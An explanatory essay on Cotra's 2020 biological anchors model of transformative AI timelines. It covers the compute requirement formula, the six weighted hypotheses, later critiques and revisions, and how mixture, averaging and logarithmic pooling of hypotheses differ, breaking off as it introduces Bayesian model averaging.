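# Weighted Mixtures of Competing Hypotheses in Compute-Based AI Timeline Models

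## How the biological anchors model turns computing power into a date

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some high level of capability. Forecasters can survey experts, or they can treat computing power as the limiting factor. In the second approach, they estimate how much computation it would take to train a sufficiently capable system, then work out when somebody could pay for it. The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), or "Bio Anchors" for short. Because nobody knows how much computation such a system would need, Cotra set out six competing hypotheses, gave each a probability, and combined them into a single distribution.

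Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. According to *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 review on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the foundation had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, and her answer was likely to affect millions of dollars in grants. Her four-part report, dated July 2020, came with a code notebook and a spreadsheet in which readers could enter their own numbers. She presented the report as a work in progress that did not represent the foundation's institutional view, and it remains a draft.

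### The event and the units

Transformative AI (TAI) is AI with an impact on the world comparable to that of the industrial revolution. The definition concerns effects, so a system could qualify without resembling a human mind. For her calculation, Cotra narrowed it to a single trained model, many copies of which would together have that impact. She did not think this was the only route to TAI, or even the most likely one. Astral Codex Ten reports that she thought TAI might well come from many interacting systems, much as the industrial revolution came from many interacting technologies. But one can try to estimate the cost of a single training run.

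The unit of computation is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Training GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP. Quantities this large and uncertain are easier to compare by their exponents, so forecasters use orders of magnitude (OOM). One OOM is a factor of ten, and 3 OOM is a factor of 1,000.

### What training would take

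The human brain is the one working example of the abilities in question. Cotra therefore tied each hypothesis to a biological quantity, its "anchor": the speed at which the brain computes, the size of the genome, or the total computation in a human lifetime or in the whole of evolution. The lifetime and evolution hypotheses give a training total almost directly. The others need a further step, from the size of a model to the cost of training it, for which Cotra used this formula:

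**training FLOP = F × H × KP^α**

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it takes in as much data as a human would in one second. H is the effective horizon length, the amount of subjective time the model must act before it gets one useful training signal. KP^α is the number of these signals it needs, where P is the number of parameters (the values that training sets) and K and α are constants that Cotra estimated from theory and from the data needs of existing models.

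Cotra's central value for F was 10¹⁶, ten times her estimate for the brain. A network of that size, built like those of 2020, would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, and with α at about 0.8 it would need roughly 10¹³ training signals. Multiplying the central values gives 10²⁹ × H. Her own distributions, which carry the uncertainty of each factor through the multiplication, centre nearer 10³⁰ × H. She considered values of H from one second to several years, and that range alone spreads the median requirement from about 10³¹ to about 10³⁸ FLOP. She called the horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty within these hypotheses.

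All these figures are for training with the methods of 2020. The computation needed to match the brain depends on how good the available algorithms are, but the brain performs the same number of operations in any year. An estimate based only on the brain would therefore have been the same in 1980 as in 2020, despite forty years of progress in algorithms. So Cotra estimated the requirement for 2020 and then lowered it for later years as algorithms improved.

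Cotra based her estimate of how fast the requirement would fall mainly on one measurement. Hernandez and Brown had retrained a series of image classifiers and found that by 2019 it took 44 times less computation to match the best result of 2012, a halving every 16 months. Cotra thought this too fast for TAI, because image classification has a clear benchmark that many people were trying to beat directly, whereas nobody can yet measure the computation needed to train a transformative model, let alone optimise it. She assumed a halving every two to three and a half years, depending on the hypothesis, and limited the total gain. The median requirement falls from 10²⁸ FLOP in 2020 to 10²⁶ by 2100 under the hypothesis that needs the least computation, and from 10⁴¹ to 10³⁶ under the one that needs the most.

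### What a developer could buy

The other side of the comparison is the computation that one training run could use, which is the number of FLOP a dollar buys multiplied by the number of dollars somebody would spend.

In 2020 a dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP. Cotra assumed the price of computing would halve every two and a half years, which gives 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar in 2025, and she set a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP per dollar late in the century. She based her spending forecast on the roughly $1 million that DeepMind had paid to train AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft II. She expected the largest training run to cost $1 billion by 2025 and that amount to double about every two years afterward.

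The model also caps spending on a training run. Judging by the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, Cotra supposed that a government might spend 1% of GDP a year on a transformative project for five years. If the whole project cost five times as much as its final training run, the run could cost 1% of one year's GDP. She applied that share to the largest national economy, which she assumed would grow by 3% a year.

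An example shows how the two sides meet. Suppose the requirement with 2020 methods were exactly 10³³ FLOP, somewhere in the middle of Cotra's range. At 2020 prices, as Astral Codex Ten works out, that much computation would have cost ten quadrillion dollars, far more than all the money in the world. Now let the requirement halve every two and a half years, and let prices and budgets move as above:

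| Year | Largest budget for one run | FLOP per dollar | FLOP within reach | FLOP required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $1 billion | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 4 × 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10³² |
| 2030 | $5.7 billion | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 6 × 10³¹ |
| 2035 | $32 billion | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | 2 × 10²⁹ | 1.6 × 10³¹ |
| 2040 | $181 billion | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3.9 × 10³⁰ |

The required run is more than half a million times too expensive in 2025 but affordable by 2040. The table leaves out the gradual flattening that Cotra built into all three trends, which would make the run affordable somewhat later.

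The same comparison works if the requirement stays at its 2020 level and better algorithms count as additional supply. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. In the last row of the table, algorithms are 256 times as efficient as in 2020, so 4.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP amount to about 1.2 × 10³³ FLOP of effective compute, just over the 10³³ required in the example. Later forecasters mostly use this second form.

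### From one crossing to a probability

The table follows a single value of the requirement. Cotra had six distributions, each spread over several OOM, and she ran the comparison for all of them:

**P(affordable by year t) = Σᵢ wᵢ × P(Rᵢ(t) ≤ C(t))**

Here wᵢ is the weight on hypothesis i, Rᵢ(t) is the computation that TAI would need in year t under that hypothesis, and C(t) is the computation that the best-funded developer could buy that year. If a hypothesis has a weight of 30% and its requirement has a 50% chance of being met in 2050, it adds 15 percentage points to that year's total. Since C(t) only rises and the requirements only fall, a run that is affordable in one year stays affordable, so the formula gives the cumulative probability up to and including year t.

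The six weights add up to 90%. Cotra reserved the remaining 10% for the possibility that TAI needs more computation than any of the hypotheses allows, and this 10% adds nothing to the weighted sum. The spreadsheet has separate entries for this share in 2025 and 2100, so a user can reduce it over time as research makes seemingly impossible things feasible.

C(t) is a single number for each year. Matthew Barnett made this his main objection to the trend forecasts in *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines*. Cotra had spent most of her time on the requirement and comparatively little on prices, spending and algorithms, which she entered as point estimates. The final distribution therefore leaves out her uncertainty about these three inputs. Its width comes from the spread within each hypothesis about the requirement and the differences between hypotheses, so a reader who treats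 it as the total uncertainty will be overconfident.

### The 2020 results

With Cotra's own inputs, the probability reaches about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, puts the 10% point at about 2032, because the curve is just under 10% in 2031 and just over 10% in 2032. Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, gives rounder figures in his lay summary, *Forecasting transformative AI*, with more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

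Two more exact figures are cited for 2036, 15% and 18%, and they refer to different events. The 18% is consistent with the affordability curve, which is at 10.6% in 2032 and rising by a little over 1.5 percentage points a year, so it would reach 17% or 18% by 2036. The 15% is the probability Cotra gave in 2020 that TAI itself would arrive by 2036.

The gap is small, but it reflects a limit of the calculation, which gives only the date when a sufficient training run becomes affordable. Hobbhahn guesses that engineering, training and economic impact could take up to four years after that. Karnofsky points to a more basic assumption, that computing power is the bottleneck. A developer also has to hire researchers, run experiments and, perhaps hardest of all, find a way to give a model an enormous number of tries at tasks such as scientific research.

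The date could also be earlier if somebody finds a cheaper method than brute-force training, or if a set of specialised systems transforms the economy before any one model could. Cotra judged that the curve was probably too high in the first years of the forecast, when there would be little time to find such shortcuts, and probably too low in the later decades. She assumed that these errors cancelled out around the middle, and rounded 2052 to 2050 as her median for TAI itself. She thought a median as early as 2040 or as late as 2080 was defensible.

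Cotra made this forecast in 2020 and no longer holds it. By 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (March 2026) wrote that her predictions about software engineering from that January already looked much too conservative. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, treats a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible but credits Cotra with seeing that progress would follow computing power.

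### Weights or parameters

Two kinds of input could have made the date too late, and the first is the set of weights. The medians of the six hypotheses run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 13 OOM. In the example above, the gap between requirement and supply closes by about 0.4 OOM a year, so each extra OOM of requirement adds two and a half years. Once spending hits its ceiling and grows only with the economy, each extra OOM adds about four years. Moving probability from a hypothesis near one end of the range to one near the other can therefore shift that part of the forecast by decades.

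The other kind of input is the parameters, which can cause just as much error. Astral Codex Ten traces most of the error to one of them, the rate of algorithmic progress. Cotra's halving times imply that algorithms improve by roughly 30% a year, while the estimate for the years since is about 200%. According to the same retrospective, one could drop every anchor except the brain, with a horizon of hours to days, and barely change the result. If that is right, the elaborate weighting of hypotheses made little difference. But the claim is about one set of weights, and Cotra published the spreadsheet so that people could try others. It therefore remains open whether the forecast depends more on the weights or on the parameters.

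## The six hypotheses and the assumptions each one bundles

Cotra converted each biological quantity into an estimate of training compute by making assumptions about AI, such as how large the model must be, how efficiently it learns and how often it gets feedback. Giving weight to a hypothesis means accepting all of its assumptions together, so one has to know them to judge whether the weights or the parameters matter more.

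| Hypothesis | Biological quantity | Median requirement with 2020 methods |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computation in one human brain from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ FLOP |
| Short Horizon Neural Network | Speed of the brain, with feedback within seconds or minutes | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Genome | Speed of the brain and number of bytes in the genome | 3 × 10³³ FLOP |
| Medium Horizon Neural Network | Speed of the brain, with feedback within hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
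| Long Horizon Neural Network | Speed of the brain, with feedback after months or years | 10³⁸ FLOP |
| Evolution | Computation in all animal brains since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ FLOP |

### The neural network family

The three neural network hypotheses differ only in horizon length. Cotra thought about them most deeply, and they influence her forecast more than the others do. All three assume a model speed centred on 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, with about 3 orders of magnitude of uncertainty on either side. She set the centre above the brain's 10¹⁵ because the network designs of 2020 seemed somewhat less sophisticated than the brain.

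Cotra next converted the model's speed into a number of parameters. A typical network performs between 1 and 100 operations per parameter each time it processes an input. She estimated from human speeds that the model must process 0.1 to 10 inputs per second. Synapses fire roughly 0.1 to 2 times a second, people read about four words a second, and the fastest human reactions take about a tenth of a second. A model running at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second would then have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Her central value, 3 × 10¹⁴, is a little below the middle of that range on a log scale, because developers have good reason to keep the number down. It is also slightly smaller than the number of synapses in the brain.

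Developers want fewer parameters because a larger network needs more data. Model size therefore raises training computation, F × H × KP^α, in two ways. A larger model performs more operations per subjective second (F), and it has more parameters (P), so it needs more training signals. If P grows in proportion to F, the total grows as F^(1+α), or F^1.8 with Cotra's exponent of 0.8. A model ten times as large then takes about 63 times as much computation to train, or nearly 2 OOM more.

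Later evidence made this effect slightly stronger. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that the best amount of training data for a language model grows in direct proportion to its number of parameters, which makes the exponent 1. Jacob Hilton calculated in a comment on nostalgebraist's 2022 post *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than current ones, they need ten times more computation than Cotra's exponent implies.

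The double effect of model size also explains why these distributions are so wide. A 3 OOM error in model size becomes an error of more than 5 OOM in training compute. The medians for neighbouring horizons are only about 3.5 OOM apart, so the distributions overlap heavily. A true requirement of 10³⁴ FLOP could come from a large model with a short horizon or a small one with a long horizon.

### Effective horizon length

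The time it takes for a model to get a useful training signal, H, depends on what it is learning. A language model learning to predict the next word gets a signal after every word. Epoch's *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* compares balancing a pole on one's hand, where feedback takes less than a second, with running a company, where it can take years. These times differ by up to eight orders of magnitude. Because H multiplies everything else in the formula, the estimated training compute differs by the same factor.

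Effective horizon length is easy to confuse with the "time horizon" that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has measured since 2025. METR (2026) explains that its figure concerns how much human labour an AI can replace. It describes what a trained system can do, whereas effective horizon length describes how the system had to learn. A model may learn almost entirely from predicting the next word and still complete tasks that take people hours. Astral Codex Ten confuses the two when it treats the shortest horizon as ruled out because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and have not yet transformed the world. The Short Horizon hypothesis also has a median requirement of 10³¹ FLOP, so the failure of much smaller training runs to produce TAI does not refute it.

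Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) and cut this span into three equal parts on a logarithmic scale:

- Short: 1 second to 17 minutes, with a median of 32 seconds.
- Medium: 17 minutes to 12 days, with a median of about 9 hours.
- Long: 12 days to 32 years, with a median of about a year.

She treated every order of magnitude within each part as equally likely. The bottom of the span is close to the shortest horizons in existing AI training, and the top is longer than a human ancestor took to grow up and reproduce.

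Cotra regarded the Long Horizon hypothesis as the naive default. She thought a single model could transform the economy only if it learned new skills about as efficiently as a person. Gradient descent, the standard training method, adjusts the parameters slightly after each batch of examples and learns far less efficiently. AlphaStar played 400,000 subjective years of StarCraft II, while a professional player trains for a few years. GPT-3 trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading. Researchers had not made gradient descent much more efficient in decades, so Cotra did not expect them to design a human-level learner by hand. She thought they would more likely use gradient descent to find a model with its own, better way of learning, an approach called meta-learning. Natural selection similarly produced animals that learn, with feedback about once a generation. By analogy, telling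 which of two models learns better might take months or years of subjective time.

The Short Horizon hypothesis assumes that a model can learn to do long tasks while training mostly on short ones. A model might learn nearly all the concepts it needs by predicting what comes next, and then need very little training on longer tasks. Cotra's example is a model for customer service calls. Much of what it has to learn is how to produce sensible English, and it gets feedback on that at almost every word. Developers might also break long decisions into short steps of reasoning and train the model on those. Or people could immediately reward actions whose benefits come much later, as adults do when they praise a child for doing homework. By Cotra's figures, OpenAI's program for the video game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, though a game lasts about 20. It won largely through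 superb short-term tactics, which made up for mediocre strategy.

The Medium Horizon hypothesis requires only that such methods partly work, reducing a horizon of months to hours or days. Some valuable work also takes about that long, such as an investor's study of a new company.

A real training process would mix several horizons, and the average depends heavily on the mix. In Cotra's simple model, a fraction q of the training examples have a horizon of one second, the same fraction of the remainder have a horizon of ten seconds, and so on up to a billion seconds. The average is 15 minutes, which is in the short range, if q is 0.8, and 4.4 years if q is 0.2. Training compute differs by about 5 OOM between these cases, and nobody knew which was closer to the truth. Cotra initially favoured the view that long-horizon examples would account for most of the compute, but ended up very uncertain.

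Experiments have not settled how horizon length affects the amount of data a model needs. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* presents tests on Dota 2, the simpler Procgen video games and a toy task with images of handwritten digits. In the toy task, the researchers varied the horizon directly and found that the data needed was not simply proportional to it, as a naive reading of the formula would suggest. Epoch tentatively concluded that the formula cannot give usable estimates for TAI. Horizon length is very hard to measure, and a developer who first trains a model on easier or related tasks needs far fewer long-horizon examples. Long tasks can also provide feedback along the way, as when someone learning to run a company gets plenty of it before the annual results come in. In the discussion below the post, its author still defended a broad spread over short, medium and long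 horizons, with a lean toward the short end. This seems fair, since the evidence gives a reason to doubt the highest estimates but hardly allows a more precise estimate.

### Genome

The human genome contains about 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of information. Evolution searched through genomes, which are short descriptions from which large brains grow, and the Genome hypothesis assumes that AI developers can search in a similar way. The model runs at 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, as in the neural network family, but has only as many parameters as the genome has bytes, about 400,000 times fewer than in that family. The horizon is between 1 and 32 years, because each signal in natural selection took about a generation to arrive. Despite this long horizon, the small number of parameters brings the median down to 3 × 10³³ FLOP, about 4.5 OOM below the Long Horizon figure. The spread is also narrower, mainly because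 biologists know the size of the genome quite precisely.

Cotra was sceptical of her own hypothesis. Taken literally, it requires a network that performs millions of operations per parameter at each step instead of 1 to 100. To design one, researchers would have to understand how the genome directs the growth of a brain, or invent something equally good without that knowledge. She argued that if this were easy, they would already have done it, because it would have saved so much computation. Even with such a design, gradient descent might not find the right parameter values.

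She found a looser reading more plausible, in which the network is an ordinary one and the size of the genome indicates only how many of the network's training examples need a long horizon. But she also had evidence against this reading. She estimated the training needed for a model a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. With the parameter count of an ordinary network, the training would take about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP and cost $200 million at 2020 prices, so it was no surprise that nobody had done it. Mice and humans have genomes of almost the same size, and with the genome's parameter count the same project would cost less than $3 million. Yet researchers had attempted meta-learning many times without any comparable success. The argument depends on the guess that a tenth of a mouse's brain is enough for the task, but it counts against both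 readings.

### Lifetime

The Lifetime calculation skips model size and horizon length altogether. A person takes about 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, to grow from an infant into a fully productive adult. At 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the brain performs

**10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 10⁹ seconds = 10²⁴ FLOP**

in that time. This is only about ten times the computation that DeepMind used for AlphaStar. Cotra did not think that developers could match the brain's efficiency, and she moved the median up by 3 OOM, to 10²⁷ FLOP. She called the size of this shift somewhat arbitrary but gave four reasons for making it a large one:

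- Existing models already needed far more experience than a person gets. GPT-3 read for about 100 human lifetimes and AlphaStar played for about 10,000.
- In the neural network family she had made the model 1 OOM larger than the brain, which adds about 2 OOM to the cost of training. A comparable allowance for the training total should therefore be more than 1 OOM.
- Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised her, had compared human technologies with their natural counterparts. The human versions were typically 1 to 3 OOM worse in the energy they consume but 3 to 5 OOM worse in what it takes to manufacture them. Training a model is more like manufacturing it.
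- Babies may be born with some grasp of faces, language and physical objects. Developers would have to find a way to build this knowledge in or let the model learn it.

She gave the distribution a standard deviation of about 5 orders of magnitude and a long tail toward higher values. Its lower end included amounts of computation that AI companies could already afford in 2020. No company had produced TAI, so she removed most of the lower end, which raised the median to 10²⁸ FLOP.

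For a model as large as the brain, the neural network formula gives a much higher figure, even if the horizon is less than a second. So little computation could suffice if the model were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the brain and learned from feedback every 1 to 10 seconds, but its design would have to be much more efficient than anything evolution produced. It could also suffice if a brain-sized model learned vastly more from each example than existing models do, but developers would have to achieve this within two to five years of trying. Cotra thought both cases unlikely.

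### Evolution

For the highest estimate, Cotra multiplied the time since the first neurons by the computation that animals perform at any moment. Neurons appeared roughly 600 million years ago, which she rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds. For the typical ancestor she used a nematode, a tiny worm with a nervous system that performs about 10⁴ FLOP per second. About 10²¹ such animals are alive at any time, so together they perform 10²⁵ FLOP per second:

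**10¹⁶ seconds × 10²⁵ FLOP per second = 10⁴¹ FLOP**

The estimate uses nematodes because together they perform slightly more computation than today's seven billion human brains, and for most of evolutionary history there were no humans. Cotra's distribution includes uncertainty about each factor and adds a further spread of about 5 orders of magnitude, mostly toward lower values.

The hypothesis holds if human engineering saves very little computation compared with rerunning natural selection from the simplest nervous systems. Cotra had good reasons to think it would save a lot. Animal populations are as large as their habitats allow, which is probably far more than an efficient search would need, and luck often decides which animals survive. By her figures, AlphaStar's entire training amounted to less than one second of evolution. If engineering saved very little, AlphaStar should have been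 about as capable as the earliest jellyfish-like animals, yet it played StarCraft II at a professional level.

She still left the median at 10⁴¹, although she had shifted the Lifetime figure. Lowering it by several OOM would have put it below the Long Horizon median, even though the Evolution hypothesis is supposed to describe a world where training methods work less well. She also suspected that her count left things out, and called leaving the median unchanged an "easy fudge" to make up for them.

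A developer who reran evolution would have to simulate an environment as well as brains. Nuño Sempere raises this omission in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* and points out that Cotra thought the model would probably use more computation than its environment but was not very confident. If she was wrong, 10⁴¹ FLOP is not a safe upper bound.

How much this matters depends on how detailed the simulation has to be. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) collects the available estimates. Sempere's figures, which range from 5 × 10²⁷ to 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP or more, would add a negligible amount to the total. At the other extreme, the blogger meanderingmoose estimated that simulating the whole Earth molecule by molecule would take 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ege Erdil calculated that the energy the Earth has received from the Sun could have powered 10⁴⁵ FLOP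 at the theoretical limit of efficiency.

Ahuja and Schmidt revised Erdil's calculation because no organism comes near that limit. They got 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP using the efficiency of the human brain and 2 × 10⁴⁰ using that of the whole human body, and proposed the lower number as an upper bound. It is only 0.7 OOM below Cotra's median, a small change for a distribution this wide, which is some reassurance that her count of worms is not wildly off. But as they note, their bound applies only to the computation evolution used, not to the computation people would need to imitate it. The estimate of 10⁶⁰ is for imitation, but it assumes that intelligence can evolve only in a world with accurately simulated molecules, which seems very unlikely.

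*Biological anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to define a set of possible AI designs that contains a sufficiently capable one and is also practical to search. For evolution, that set was the genomes it could reach by mutation. Without an equivalent, a developer with 10⁴¹ FLOP would not know what to run. This objection would remain even if simulating an environment took no compute. It challenges the idea of an upper bound more than any correction to the number would, and Cotra's model can account for it only in the unassigned weight.

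### Different rates of progress

The hypotheses also differ in how fast and how far better algorithms lower their requirements after 2020:

| Hypothesis | Requirement halves every | Room for improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 2 OOM |
| Short Horizon | 3 years | 2 OOM |
| Genome | 3 years | 3 OOM |
| Medium Horizon | 2 years | 3 OOM |
| Long Horizon | 2 years | 4 OOM |
| Evolution | 2 years | 5 OOM |

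Cotra allows less improvement under the Lifetime hypothesis because, if a small amount of computation is already enough, there is less waste to remove. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute quote this reasoning in their comparison of her inputs with those of other forecasters. It fits the numbers in the table, where the 2020 median under the Lifetime hypothesis is 10²⁸ FLOP, 4 OOM more than a human brain uses while growing up. An improvement of 4 OOM, as under the Long Horizon hypothesis, would eventually make AI training as efficient as human learning. Cotra's limit of 2 OOM leaves it a hundred times less efficient.

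Someone who moves weight from Long Horizon to Lifetime therefore changes three inputs at once. The starting requirement falls by 10 OOM, but progress becomes slower and ends sooner. The gap between the two medians narrows from 10 OOM to 8 by 2100. It would have stayed constant if all six hypotheses shared a single rate of progress.

### A continuum cut into three

Horizon length is continuous, so Cotra could have modeled the neural network family with one distribution from a second to 32 years and made the other inputs depend on horizon length. Her three hypotheses are already close to this. They cover adjoining ranges, and each spreads its probability evenly on a logarithmic scale, so their weights set the heights of three steps in one long distribution. Short, Medium and Long Horizon are less like rival theories than Lifetime and Evolution are, because they are three ranges of one parameter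 in a single theory.

The steps do some harm at the boundaries. Consider one training problem with a horizon of 16 minutes and another with a horizon of 18. In 2020 the second costs about 12% more. But 16 minutes counts as short, with 2 OOM of room for improvement, and 18 minutes counts as medium, with 3 OOM and faster progress. Late in the century the problem with the longer horizon is therefore nearly ten times cheaper, which makes no sense. A continuous version avoids this. Cotra's limits for the three ranges lie on a straight line,

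**room for improvement in OOM = 1.5 + ⅓ log₁₀ H**

with H in seconds. If one uses this line for every horizon, the requirement rises smoothly with H in every period. The categories also make it hard to represent change over time. Cotra expected developers to get better at shortening horizons by 2030 or 2040, and wrote that a more accurate model would gradually shift probability toward the short end. Her weights stay fixed.

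The six hypotheses also share assumptions about the brain, so an error in one of these can move all six estimates in the same direction. If each synapse does ten times as much computation as Cotra assumed, the Lifetime, Genome and Evolution estimates rise by 1 OOM. The three neural network estimates rise by about 1.8 OOM, because a larger model needs both more computation per data point and more data points. A reader who sees six separate curves may mistake them for independent estimates.

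Bundling the assumptions makes them easier to debate. An AI researcher may have evidence about whether predicting the next word is enough to produce a transformative model, but few people have a view on how strongly horizon length correlates with the limits of algorithmic progress. A single curve for the total requirement is simpler still, but it gives critics even less to dispute. In the discussion of *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future*, one forecaster centres such a curve on 10³² FLOP with 2023 algorithms and gives it a standard deviation of about 3 OOM. If new evidence showed that short horizons suffice, the forecaster would have to decide by intuition how far to move the curve. With Cotra's structure, the forecaster would raise the Short Horizon weight, which would change both the requirement and the rate of progress.

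In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, David Roodman, who reviewed a draft in April 2020, favours a single model with two levels of training. At the lower level, a network learns its parameters, as an animal learns while it grows up. At the upper level, researchers search for a better design, as evolution did. The compute for one lifetime of learning and the number of designs to try would then be two factors in the same estimate. In Cotra's model, they belong to two competing hypotheses, with medians 13 orders of magnitude apart.

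## What it means to put a weight on a hypothesis

The Lifetime and Evolution hypotheses have the lowest and highest medians, 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP. Suppose a forecaster ignores the other four hypotheses and gives each of these two a weight of 50%. The forecaster could combine them in several ways, and the results would differ by many orders of magnitude.

### Adding, averaging and multiplying

Cotra's model uses a mixture. If pᵢ(x) is the probability density of a requirement x under hypothesis i, and the weights add up to 1, the mixture is

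**p(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ pᵢ(x)**

This is equivalent to picking a hypothesis at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then drawing a requirement from that hypothesis's distribution. Each draw comes from a single hypothesis, not a compromise between two. The weights multiply probabilities, not amounts of computation. Cotra's six weights add up to only 90%, so she added a seventh, "dummy" distribution for the remainder. She placed it arbitrarily, because it only brings the total on her chart to 100%.

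Suppose both distributions are bell curves on a logarithmic scale, each with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. (Cotra's own are much wider.) The mixture then has one peak at 10²⁸ FLOP and another at 10⁴¹, with almost no probability between them. The probability that the requirement lies within 1 OOM of the midpoint is about 1 in 50 million. The chance that somebody can afford to train TAI would climb to 50% as budgets passed 10²⁸ FLOP and then stay there for decades.

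A forecaster might instead average the two medians. Their arithmetic mean is 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP, which depends almost entirely on the larger number. It would hardly change if the Lifetime median were 10³⁸ instead of 10²⁸, and even a 99% weight on Lifetime would lower it only to 10³⁹. Averaging the exponents treats the hypotheses more evenly and gives the geometric mean, 10³⁴·⁵ or about 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP. But with distributions this narrow, that amount is nearly impossible under either hypothesis.

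Logarithmic pooling multiplies the distributions. One raises each density to the power of its weight, multiplies the results, and rescales the product so that the total probability is 1:

**p(x) ∝ Πᵢ pᵢ(x)^wᵢ**

In the example, multiplication gives a single bell curve centred on 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP, again with a standard deviation of 1 OOM. If an amount has zero probability under one hypothesis, it has zero probability in the result, however small that hypothesis's weight. Narrow distributions also influence the result more than wide ones. If the Evolution curve had a standard deviation of 3 OOM, the centre of the result would move to about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, close to the Lifetime median, even with equal weights.

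| Method | Result in the example | Chance of a requirement within 1 OOM of 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of the medians | 5 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP | None given, as the result is one number |
| Geometric mean of the medians | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | None given, as the result is one number |
| Logarithmic pool | One peak at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP | 68% |
| Mixture | Peaks at 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹ FLOP | About 1 in 50 million |

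The spread of a mixture has two sources, the uncertainty within each hypothesis and the disagreement between them. With μᵢ and σᵢ for the mean and standard deviation of each hypothesis in OOM, and μ for the overall mean,

**variance = Σᵢ wᵢσᵢ² + Σᵢ wᵢ(μᵢ − μ)²**

The first term is 1 and the second is 6.5², or 42.25, so the mixture has a standard deviation of about 6.6 OOM. Nearly all of the variance comes from the disagreement between the hypotheses.

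Wider distributions put more probability between the two peaks. If each bell curve had a standard deviation of 5 OOM, which is nearer to Cotra's figures for these two hypotheses, the mixture would still have two peaks, but the lowest point between them would be more than four-fifths as high as the peaks. Her other four hypotheses would add probability there too, because their medians lie between 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹.

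### What a weight is the probability of

A weight cannot be the probability that a hypothesis "would work", because these probabilities could add up to far more than 100%. A developer who can train TAI with 10²⁸ FLOP can also train it with 10⁴¹ FLOP, even if the extra compute is wasted. So if the Lifetime hypothesis works, all the others do too.

Cotra therefore defines each hypothesis's weight as the probability that the smallest sufficient amount of compute "is distributed roughly as that hypothesis would predict". This minimum is a single number, so it cannot be near both 10²⁸ and 10⁴¹. This lets Cotra calculate weights by subtraction. Cotra gave a 90% chance that the Evolution hypothesis or one requiring less compute would work, and an 80% chance that Long Horizon or one requiring less compute would, which leaves 10% for Evolution itself.

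The minimum is a single number, and a single number does not have a distribution, so it is unclear what would make it true that the minimum was "distributed" as, say, the Medium Horizon hypothesis predicts.

One could judge a hypothesis by the amount of computation alone. Cotra does this in a footnote, counting a hypothesis as working out if any training run's computation falls squarely within its range, whether or not the run resembles her description. She needs this rule to estimate the chance that none of the six hypotheses would work. The rule works for that estimate, which depends only on whether at least one succeeds, but it cannot define the separate weights because the ranges overlap.

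Suppose, for simplicity, that the Short Horizon, Genome, Medium Horizon and Long Horizon hypotheses have equal weights and a standard deviation of 3 OOM each. If the minimum turned out to be 10³⁴ FLOP, Bayes' rule would give probabilities of 33% each for Genome and Medium Horizon, 20% for Short Horizon and 14% for Long Horizon, so knowing the exact minimum would still not show which of the four was right.

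One could instead judge each hypothesis by its explanation for the amount of compute, for example whether the model needed feedback within hours or days. This separates the hypotheses much better, but it leaves gaps in the list. TAI might need 10³⁴ FLOP for a reason that nobody has thought of. All six explanations would then be false, and the unassigned weight would not cover the case, since Cotra reserved it for requirements above the Evolution range. Judging the hypotheses by amount alone would cover this case, but the hypotheses would then overlap.

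Cotra was sceptical of the Lifetime and Evolution anchors, so to draw each curve she assumed for the sake of argument that its anchor was the best one to work with and asked where the requirement would probably lie. Her method suggests a compromise, in which a weight could be the probability that an anchor is the most informative of the six. An anchor can be the most informative even if the story behind it is wrong in its details, and at most one can be. The mixture then applies the law of total probability by multiplying each anchor's weight by the distribution that holds if that anchor is the most informative, and adding the products.

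The drawback is that nobody could check such a weight, or even measure the minimum computation required. A successful training run shows only that the minimum was no higher than the amount it used, and Cotra's figures are for the methods of 2020, which developers have since replaced.

Overlap between the hypotheses' distributions does not make the forecast's arithmetic wrong, because the date depends only on their weighted sum. But it does limit what a forecaster can learn, because finding out how much computation a system needed gives little evidence about which hypothesis is true.

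### When one hypothesis is supposed to be true

Statisticians have a standard method for combining models when one of them is true and nobody knows which. In Bayesian model averaging, the forecaster calculates a prediction from each model and weights it by the probability of that model given the data:

**P(outcome | data) = Σₖ P(outcome | model k, data) × P(model k | data)**

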